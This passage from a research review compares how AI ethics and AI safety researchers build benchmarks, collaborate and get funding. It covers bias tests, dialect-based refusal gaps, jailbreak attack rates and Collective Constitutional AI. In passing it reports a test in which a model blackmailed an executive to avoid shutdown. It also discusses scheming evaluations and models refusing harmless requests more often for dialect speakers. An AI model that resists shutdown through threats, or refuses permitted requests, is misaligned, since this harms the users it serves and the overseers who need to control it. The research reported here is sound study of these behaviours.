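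Some of their other claims are stronger than the objection requires. They say that language models cannot reason or examine their own workings, so a model's explanation of a refusal is only more predicted text. Whether models can reason is disputed, but the objection holds as long as stated reasons can omit what changed a decision, as happened in Karvonen and Marks's résumé tests. The claim that RLHF spreads the values and speech of dominant groups is plausible, given who designs the models and writes the instructions, but it rests mostly on argument rather than measurements of RLHF's own contribution.

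The remedies differ too. Casper and colleagues recommend several independent layers of protection, since each will have gaps. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that further training, or removing some of a network's neurons, can undo the safety effects of RLHF fairly easily, which is one reason not to rely on it alone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want to design institutions and decision procedures along with the technology, so that democratic bodies and the people affected help decide what a system is for. Some later projects, such as PRISM and Collective Constitutional AI, have at least consulted a wider public about what models should do.

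Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, without working out how the two affect each other. RLHF makes that division hard to maintain. A rater gives a single verdict covering an answer's accuracy, tone, safety and bias, and the reward model combines it with other raters' verdicts. A fairness team that recruits more varied raters therefore changes the target the alignment team is optimising. When the alignment team lowers the penalty for drifting from the original model, fewer answers reflect the minority's preferences.

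Both teams would need many of the same facts to notice this. Casper and colleagues propose that companies disclose how they chose and trained their raters, how often the raters agreed, and whether the reward model treated disagreement as noise. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also complain that the public rarely learns who produced the ratings. But Casper and colleagues would accept companies disclosing details privately to auditors where publishing them might help others misuse the technology, and the student who never heard about the grant would then be no better informed.

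## Why no shared benchmark emerged

Disclosures about raters can show how a developer trained one model, but comparing many models requires a common test. A benchmark consists of a task, a score and a claim about what the score shows. In a spelling benchmark, the task might be to correct 1,000 sentences, the score might be the share corrected, and the claim might be that a high-scoring model will proofread well. People can accept the task and score but reject the claim, for instance because all the sentences came from newspapers and the model will proofread medical notes.

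AI ethics and AI safety both have many benchmarks, but their tests for robustness, interpretability and value specification use different tasks and support different claims. A good score on one community's test is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other's.

### Robustness tested with pixels and with dialects

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, standardised the testing of image classifiers against attack. One of their tasks uses the ten classes of small photographs on which Xu and colleagues compared cats with cars. Suppose the photograph shows a deer. An attacker who knows the whole network may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255, and the network gets credit only if it answers "deer" whatever the change. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of photographs (x, y) for which

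f(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ

Testers cannot check every possible change to a photograph, so they run four attacks in turn and count the photographs that the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper limit on its robustness. The developers of one network had reported 52.4 percent, but the four attacks reduced that to 18.5 percent and a more persistent attack reduced it to 7.4 percent. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it omits ordinarily trained networks, which would show how much the defences reduce accuracy.

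Ethics researchers are more likely to vary who is speaking to a model than to alter the pixels of an image. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, a FAccT paper, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open language models complete sentences such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some instructions were in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In others, the user wrote in standard English and said he was Black, white or Singaporean. Saying he was Black made refusals more common, while writing in dialect reduced them almost to zero. But dialect users also got more negative text, especially about politics and religion. These findings are tentative because the researchers tested only one wording per dialect and drafted it with a language model's help instead of asking native speakers to write it.

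Resistance to attack and equal performance across dialects such as Singlish are separate properties, and a system may have one without the other. Croce and colleagues analyse "fairness", but they use the word for differences between classes of image, such as deer, which lost an unusual amount of accuracy under attack. More robust networks generally had smaller differences between classes, though one training method widened them.

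### Interpretability tested with readers and with planted aims

Interpretability has no benchmark of similar standing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) left transparency out of its large review of safety benchmarks because transparency had no well-established ones. The closest equivalent on the safety side is the auditing game, in which researchers search for an aim planted in a model.

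On the ethics side, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares how readable a model's explanations are when questions arrive in different dialects. It uses the Flesch reading-ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Suppose a model explains the same sum to two users who differ only in dialect. One gets sentences of 10 words averaging 1.3 syllables, which score about 87 for reading ease, roughly right for an eleven-year-old. The other gets sentences of 20 words averaging 1.6 syllables, which score about 51 and suit someone near the end of secondary school. The model may be talking down to the first user. In a version of Llama without its safeguards, answers to questions in African American English scored 11 percent higher on this scale, while accuracy fell by only 1 percent, so safety training may have been limiting this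 tendency.

A reading-ease score doesn't help an auditor find a model's hidden aim, because a false explanation can be easy to read. Even if she finds the aim, she still won't know whether the model talks down to some of its users.

### Values tested with stereotypes and with blackmail

*BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), is the best-known test of bias in language models. In one item, a girl and a boy stay after their first maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The model can choose the girl, the boy or an answer such as "not known", which is correct because the text doesn't say. Another version supplies the answer by adding that one of them found the class too easy and the other was scared of failing. Every item also has a companion question, here who is good at maths, to detect models that choose the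 same label whatever the question. The benchmark has 58,492 questions about nine kinds of stereotype.

When the text gives the answer, the bias score is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For unanswerable questions, the bias score s is multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 such questions, and 15 of its 20 other answers fit the stereotype. Then s is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percent. The most biased model in the original study followed the stereotype in about 77 percent of its errors on these questions.

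In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a prominent test of misalignment by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues. In one scenario, a model handling email for an invented company reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers measured how often the model tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. The scenario is contrived, and the researchers knew of no such case in real use.

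A model could answer "not known" to every question about the maths class and still blackmail the executive, or leave him alone and still assume that the girl is bad at maths. A model may also do better on either test if it recognises it. Haq and Saldías cite research in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on BBQ but significant bias on less obvious tests.

### Suites that put the tests side by side

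Several benchmark collections include tests from both traditions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) has separate measures for accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity. One of its tasks, BBQ, has its own bias score. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard, including weapons and hate.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), by Boxin Wang and colleagues, covers eight subjects, including stereotypes, adversarial robustness, machine ethics and fairness. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses two of its tests on compressed language models. In one, the researchers add jailbreak instructions and count how often a model misjudges the morality of an action. In the other, the model predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, and the researchers compare the results by race, sex and age. They don't try to jailbreak the model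 during the income predictions, so the two scores don't show whether an attack would make its decisions more unequal. One part of *DecodingTrust* combines the concerns by testing whether models agree with stereotypes after receiving instructions meant to weaken their safeguards.

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, also present bias and misalignment results separately. OpenAI's card for o1 (2024) has BBQ scores in one section and tests for scheming in another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports BBQ scores separately from results on a version of the blackmail scenario. A company can add a bias test to its card without revising the misalignment tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence".

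In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) present the existing test that comes closest to requiring both resistance to attack and equal protection across groups. They object that safety benchmarks usually pool hateful requests about all groups under one label. Their benchmark has 43,961 requests for hateful text about 16 minority groups, with equal numbers for each group in a given language, and they calculate the share of requests about each group that a model safely refuses. Across 14 models, this share varied by up to 42 percent within a single model depending on the group, and larger models had wider gaps. They attribute the variation solely to the group targeted, but they built the requests from different hateful texts for each group, so some texts may have been harder to recognise. The test also compares groups targeted by abuse, not groups of people using the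 model.

### Two critiques that ask for different virtues

Su Lin Blodgett, Gilsinia Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four datasets of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and Winogender, the two on which InstructGPT failed to improve. The team included Wallach and used the same theory of measurement as her work with Jacobs. They found that the datasets often lacked a clear definition of what they measured. Some pairs expressed no meaningful stereotype, and others changed more than one thing at a time. In an invented example, a model that rates "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" as likelier than the same sentence about Peruvians may only be reflecting a real difference in diet.

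BBQ avoids some of these faults. Each template targets a stereotype with a documented source, and at least four of five crowdworkers had to agree on the right answers. But Parrish and colleagues accepted personal blogs as documentation and covered only stereotypes familiar in the United States. They warn that a low bias score does not prove that a model is unbiased.

Ren and colleagues worried that if safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. To test whether safety scores rise with capability, they collected scores for 26 chat models on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They gave each model a capability score using the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation.

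Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If three models rank 1, 2, 3 on capability and 1, 3, 2 on safety, ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, or 50 percent. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40 percent as low. Because they scored every test so that higher meant safer, a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

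| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, answer not given | Stereotyped guesses | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions, such as on loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, answer given | Reading despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Pronouns and occupations | 75.6% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
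| AdvGLUE | Altered text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Text altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks people wrote | Misuse | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks a model wrote (TAP) | Misuse | −42.8% |
| Computed nonsense suffixes (GCG) | Misuse | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Small worst-case changes to photographs | Attacks like those in RobustBench | −41.8% |

The measure of capability for the two image tests was ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The word "robustness" therefore covers both tests that mostly track capability and tests that don't. Two tests of how models tend to behave also correlated negatively with capability, at −66.8 percent for sycophancy and −49.9 percent for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. These figures come from models of 2024 or earlier, so newer safeguards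 may have changed the pattern. The correlations are also calculated across different models, so even a high one does not mean that a particular safety method failed to improve the model it was used on.

A benchmark can withstand the criticism that it tracks capability but not the criticism that it measures its subject badly. CrowS-Pairs has a low correlation with capability, but Blodgett and colleagues doubted that it measured stereotyping properly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

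The critiques also serve different purposes. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models become more capable. On that view, studying a bias that disappears in larger models is a poor use of their time. But the bias still matters to an ethics researcher auditing a hiring tool that has it, even if next year's model will not. The 76.8 percent correlation could therefore justify dropping a test from a safety benchmark but not from an audit.

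More recent work applies measurement theory to AI safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the usual score in jailbreak research. Its co-authors include Wallach and Barocas, who helped bring questions of measurement into fairness research. The paper sets two conditions for comparing these rates: the quantities must be comparable in principle, and the experiments must measure them accurately. For example, one study might count only an attack's first attempt, while another counts the best of many. An attack that works 10 percent of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, so ranking two models by these figures would be meaningless.

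They also distinguish the true criterion for a successful attack from the judge, often another language model, that researchers use to approximate it. Even a perfect judge is no help if the criterion is bad. They give the deliberately silly example of defining unsafe answers as those containing the word "hibiscus". They add that researchers increasingly question the usual practice of equating safety with refusal. *Measuring the Machine* goes further, arguing that benchmarks help shape what they appear to measure and that evaluators should report distributions of values instead of single verdicts.

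### Resistance to misuse under a fairness constraint

Roytburg and Miller describe their joint test of jailbreak resistance and group fairness in one sentence and do not specify its design. One version would present the same harmful and harmless requests in two dialects and record how often a model refuses. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Harmful, standard English | Harmful, African American English | Harmless, standard English | Harmless, African American English |
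|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% refused | 84% refused | 3% refused | 4% refused |
| B | 88% refused | 87% refused | 4% refused | 5% refused |
| C | 97% refused | 96% refused | 5% refused | 17% refused |

If 90 percent of requests are in standard English, the average refusal rate for harmful requests is 94.8 percent for model A, 87.9 percent for B and 96.9 percent for C, so an ordinary safety benchmark would rank C first, A second and B third. Model A would fail if the benchmark also required that refusal rates for harmful requests differ by at most 5 points between dialects.

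Safety researchers could accept that result too, because an attacker free to choose the dialect would get past A more often than B.

The communities would probably disagree about C, which is the hardest to misuse but refuses about one in six harmless requests in African American English. If the 5-point rule also covers harmless requests, C fails and only B passes, although B complies with 12 percent of harmful requests in standard English. A safety researcher might accept the extra refusals when the harmful requests concern weapons. An ethics researcher would ask why speakers of one dialect should face most of them. Whether C is acceptable may depend on the mix of requests, which someone has to choose.

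A model could also meet a limit on the gap by doing worse in its better dialect. Model A could pass the rule on harmful requests by refusing only 88 percent of them in standard English, which would not make anyone safer. Scoring each model by its worse dialect would remove this incentive, as the group objective does for classifiers, but would not settle how to weigh wrongful refusals against harmful answers.

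The designers would also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test in African languages, found that models gave fewer harmful answers in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, but many of the other replies in Igbo and Amharic were off-topic rather than refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise warns that poor writing in such languages can be mistaken for caution. A safety researcher may count an incoherent reply to a dangerous request as a success because the attacker learned nothing, while an ethics researcher sees it as a sign that the model serves speakers of that language badly.

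Automated judges make a shared benchmark harder to build. In one comparison in *TukaBench*, an automated judge agreed with the majority of native speakers on 70.5 percent of replies in Swahili but only 47.8 percent in Yoruba. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lets human judgment override the automated judge when the two disagree about a refusal. It also found models that gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions, which a count of refusals does not capture.

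Using people costs more, and small samples cannot detect small gaps. If a model refuses about 90 percent of harmful requests and the test has 200 separate requests per dialect, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points, which is more than the 5-point limit. With 50 requests per dialect, the number that native speakers labelled for each model and language in *TukaBench*, the margin would be nearly 12 points.

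Small changes in prompt format can also affect results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), one Llama model refused 42 percent of prompts in African American English and 39 percent in standard English. When each prompt contained both dialects, the refusal rate fell to 11 percent for each dialect. The refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging people, so refusing may have been the right response.

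The communities might also disagree over who should see the test. MLCommons keeps the attacks in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) secret so that developers cannot train for them and others cannot misuse them. But speakers of a dialect would need to see the requests to tell whether the wording resembles their own.

Even if all of this were settled, the benchmark would test only how a model responds to its users. The blackmail scenario has no malicious user, so a model could refuse every harmful request in both dialects, answer every harmless one, and still threaten the executive.

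## Joint papers, projects and funding

Researchers from the two communities could write papers, run projects or apply for grants together without agreeing on a benchmark. Two surveys of published papers find little work of this kind, but they count different things, and both headline figures are easy to misread. A few individual projects and two American funding programmes provide more direct evidence.

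### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including AIES, FAccT and the largest meetings on machine learning and language. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. For each of the remaining 6,442 papers, they calculated

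s = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

Papers with a score of 1 count as safety, those with a score of 0 as ethics, and those in between as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5 percent of the total).

The keywords are a crude guide to what a paper is about. The safety list includes "interpretability", "explainability" and "human feedback", as well as common words such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "transparency". A study of explanations for refused loans could therefore count as safety research, and a fairness audit could count as mixed because it mentions validation. Conversely, a paper that combines the two sets of concerns would not count as mixed if all its keywords came from one list.

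In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. They also matched 41 percent of the papers that did not belong under safety and 56 percent of those that did not belong under ethics. The language model corrected most of these mistakes, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with nearly all of them. However, the model only filtered the papers, and the keywords still determined whether each one counted as safety or ethics.

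Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors from the same side. If two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent, so the division looks deep.

Part of it follows from how they labelled the authors. An author's label comes from the keywords in her papers, and co-authors share a paper's keywords. If a researcher with only safety papers writes with someone who has only ethics papers, a safety keyword in the new paper makes the ethics researcher mixed, and an ethics keyword makes the safety researcher mixed. A link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author is therefore impossible, however much the communities collaborate. Every link between the two communities has to involve one of the mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of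 the network.

The published percentages suggest what happened to those mixed authors. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent of theirs with other ethics researchers. Suppose every link joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. For every link across the divide, there are then 73.5/26.5 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 68.2/31.8 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share of links that stay on one side is

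(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the reported figure, so Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to one side. In that case, the 83.1 percent are people who lean one way, and many of them have used both vocabularies, although Roytburg and Miller describe them as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

They checked the figure by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, which produced much less clustering. But shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together, so the real figure would be higher than the shuffled one even if the communities had no particular reluctance to work together. The safest conclusion is that most papers use a single vocabulary and that co-authors tend to use the same one.

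### How much depends on a few connectors

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 58.0 percent of these chains passed through the 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors.

In the same network with shuffled labels, the figure was 52.9 percent, so any two groups picked at random from these authors would depend on the same prolific people almost as much. When Roytburg and Miller rearranged the links at random, keeping each author's number of co-authors, the figure was 38.3 percent. Most of the concentration thus comes from the general pattern of collaboration among these researchers, and only about 5 points from the division between safety and ethics. For the top 5 percent of authors, the difference was even smaller, 88.1 percent compared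 with 86.4.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top group's share from 58.0 percent to zero. Roytburg and Miller see this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the share also fell to zero when the labels were shuffled.

The length of the chains is somewhat better evidence of separation. Five links or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent under random labelling. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs within safety but only 15.0 percent for pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered across many small groups, which may explain some of their apparent distance from AI safety. At seven links, the difference between pairs within a community and pairs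 across the two communities was no longer statistically significant.

The study covers only conference papers, so it misses safety research that appears only in preprints and blog posts.

### Papers that discuss the other community

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether the text of a paper deals with the other community at all. They collected all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT up to July 2025, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which sorts the papers into four groups:

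| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

The full text of 19 papers was unavailable. Of the rest, 95.4 percent were disengaged and 1.7 percent were bridging. Bridging was more common among safety papers (38, or 2.14 percent) than among ethics papers (21, or 1.19 percent). Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's outlook, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

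The "disengaged" label can apply even to papers that combine topics from both fields. Nanda and colleagues' paper on whether face classifiers protect some groups less well against attack appeared at FAccT, so it belongs to this collection. It joins fairness and robustness in a single formula, but a researcher can do that without discussing anything the AI safety community believes. Under the scoring rules, such a paper cannot count as bridging because its engagement score would be low. If the model also classified its use of the other field's techniques as purely methodological, the paper would count as disengaged. The 95.4 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely researchers discuss the other community than of how often they study the same problem.

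Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on the 172 papers it had first placed in one of the three rare groups and on 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher values are not an independent check of the model.

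A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out many missed papers. Even if none of the 100 belonged in the bridging group, up to about 3 percent of all disengaged papers might, because at that rate a sample of 100 would include no bridging papers about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That would be roughly 100 missed papers, more than the 59 the model found. Together, the missed and found papers would still make up less than 5 percent of the collection.

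### Which of the three problems bring papers together

The topics of the 59 bridging papers differ greatly from those of the disengaged papers:

| Topic | Bridging papers | Disengaged papers | Difference survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning and norms, as a remedy | 30.51% | 9.87% | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Learning rewards or preferences, as a remedy | 25.42% | 10.14% | Not reported for bridging papers |
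| Robustness and resistance to attack | 0% | 20.19% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Noise and outliers | 0% | 12.27% | No (p = 0.07) |
| Transparency and interpretability, as a remedy | 3.39% | 18.62% | No |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, as a risk | 47.46% | 35.43% | No |

The correction is necessary because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared many topics across several groups of papers, and some large differences will arise by chance in so many comparisons. Take noise and outliers. If bridging papers dealt with this topic as often as disengaged papers do, the chance that none of the 59 would mention it is

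(1 − 0.1227)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0004

This result would be convincing if it were the only comparison. After the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, the p-value is 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The same calculation for robustness gives about 0.000002, and that difference remains clearly significant.

Papers from the two fields meet most often on value specification, but they also clash there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe bridging papers that use a safety technique, such as reward modelling, to work on an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Reward learning appears in 37.5 percent of the confrontational papers, and the difference from the disengaged papers remains significant after correction (p = 0.004). Some of these confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine disputed values into a single training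 target.

The result for interpretability is weaker. In each of the three rare groups, 36 to 41 percent of papers mentioned opaque or inaccessible automated decisions as a harm, compared with 27 percent of disengaged papers. Yet only 2 of the 59 bridging papers dealt with methods for making systems more transparent. Similarly, papers in the rare groups cited discrimination as a harm more often than disengaged papers did, but offered fewer techniques for reducing it. None of these differences is statistically significant after correction, so they are only suggestive.

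Evaluation might be a better basis for joint work than robustness, interpretability or value specification. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model sort the arguments in the rare papers, the most common theme was whether evaluations justify the safety claims people base on them, which appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field. The complaint in the ethics papers was that benchmarks lack clear definitions, and in the safety papers it was that probes may detect a word like "not" instead of truthfulness. Nobody independently checked this sorting, but the complaints are much the same.

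Neither survey shows who chose a paper's question, directed the work or funded it. Those facts help determine whether a project was joint, and they can be found only by examining individual cases.

### An AI constitution written by the public

The strongest candidate for a joint project is in value specification. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers train a model on written principles such as "choose the response that is least harmful". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* considers this more transparent than relying on raters' choices because the public can read and debate the principles, although Anthropic initially wrote them itself.

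*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let members of the public write a model's constitution. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, led the work equally with Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt of Anthropic, which supplied the training method and the baseline constitution. They presented the work at FAccT.

They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the survey company did not track race. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that the training could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. This left 275 statements.

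They then had to choose among the statements. A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one, so they sorted participants into groups by how they voted and scored each statement s by

GAC(s) = ∏_g P(agree | g, s)

This "group-aware consensus" score multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement. Participants fell into two groups based on their voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Suppose one group contains 65 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of that group and 60 percent of the other agree with a statement, overall support is 83 percent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the statement fails. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

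*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this because a rule needed the support of about 72 percent of each group to pass. But it protects only groups large enough to appear in the voting patterns. People with a rare disability would be a tiny part of either group, and a rule that mattered only to them could fail even if all of them supported it. In this case, the public did approve a principle that Anthropic's own constitution lacked, about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

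Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers. The two models did equally well on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. This difference was only just statistically significant.

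This is the closest thing to a joint agenda in the record. People from two organisations led it together, addressed a problem that both communities can recognise (developers alone should not decide how these models behave), and tested for both bias and harmlessness. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, which was the project's purpose, and called for better tests. A year later, *C3AI* (2025), which studied how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a particular principle.

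They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. For example, a user might ask for medical information that would help most people but endanger a few, and the public never voted on whether being helpful or avoiding harm should come first. None of the tests looked for an unintended aim, so a safety researcher worried about misalignment would learn little from them.

### A dataset, a workshop and a conference

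Other candidates gave researchers something to share but no common research question. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains judgments of language models by 1,500 people, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and many conversations were about subjects on which cultures disagree. Each rating links to the rater's anonymised profile.

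That link lets researchers study the "hidden context" that Siththaranjan and colleagues worried about. If 40 percent of raters prefer an answer that training will almost eliminate, researchers can check whether those raters tend to share a religion or an income bracket. An ethics researcher could use the data to identify people whose preferences a model fails to reflect, and a safety researcher could use it to build a reward model that predicts human choices more accurately. But they could work separately and judge their results by different standards. The dataset includes only English speakers.

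A December 2021 workshop on the political economy of reinforcement learning went further towards a common question. It took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to the PERLS Group (2021), which ran it, the sponsor was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, with support from the Simons Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Snoswell, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) introduced the workshop as its organisers in *Welcome*. LSTS, a law and technology research group in Brussels, announced that its member Mireille Hildebrandt would open the discussion with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

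The call for papers treated value specification as a single problem with a technical and a political side. To use reinforcement learning, a designer has to reduce a vague situation to actions, observations and rewards. The organisers asked whose judgment should guide those choices and how stakeholders could have a say in evaluating the system. Engineers could have submitted work on reward hacking, and lawyers could have submitted work on accountability.

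The workshop received only six submissions and accepted five, on environmental policy, online marketplaces, price collusion between algorithms, the design of aligned systems and the supply of public goods. The low number may be due more to the subject being new than to a lack of interest, since the group had grown out of a research programme and a reading group only a year earlier.

Some of the organisers continued to work together. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) warned in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that such systems are easy to exploit and called for caution in using them outside games. Three of the five authors had organised the workshop, and another was Sarah Dean, who had written the 2021 history of AI subfields with Andrus. Gilbert (2022) discussed public policy for these systems in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The workshop therefore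 led to further joint work, but mostly among people who were already working together.

The largest attempt to bring the two communities together is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Roytburg and Miller published their study in its proceedings in July 2026. They praised the conference for combining the two fields but complained that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

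*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly from people who had attended the 2026 conference. One interviewee felt that the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought its opportunities for contact were superficial and had not quite worked that year. These are the opinions of two people, but both came from the audience the conference was meant to attract.

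In the survey, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers said they collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than researchers in governance or those who study AI in its social setting. A technical researcher may work on ethics rather than safety, for example by designing fairness algorithms. The survey may overstate how common collaboration is, because people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably more open to it than most.

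### Two funding programmes at one agency

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded both kinds of research through separate programmes, each with private partners. NSF issued its first call for research on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019, and later set up a programme on safe learning systems with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The fairness column below shows what NSF offered to fund in its 2021 call, and the safety column shows what it offered to fund in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

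| | Fairness programme | Safe-learning programme |
|---|---|---|
| Private partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Planned funding | $7.6 million | $20 million over two years |
| Planned awards | 10 to 12 | About 9 a year |
| Size of an award | $600,000 to $1 million | Up to $1.5 million |
| What a project had to offer | A fairness aim and a computational advance | A precisely stated safety property and evidence that the system has it |
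| Work it turned away | Projects centred on new privacy techniques | Defence against attackers; ordinary gains in accuracy |

Each programme covered parts of all three problems. The fairness call covered algorithms that could adjust when training and test data came from different population groups, a form of robustness to distribution shift. It also listed explainability and participatory design. The safety call listed robustness, rare extreme events and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. According to that call, researchers might need to read a model's "internal logic" to find behaviour that testing would miss, and systems could competently pursue unintended objectives. Both programmes accepted work on medicine and criminal justice.

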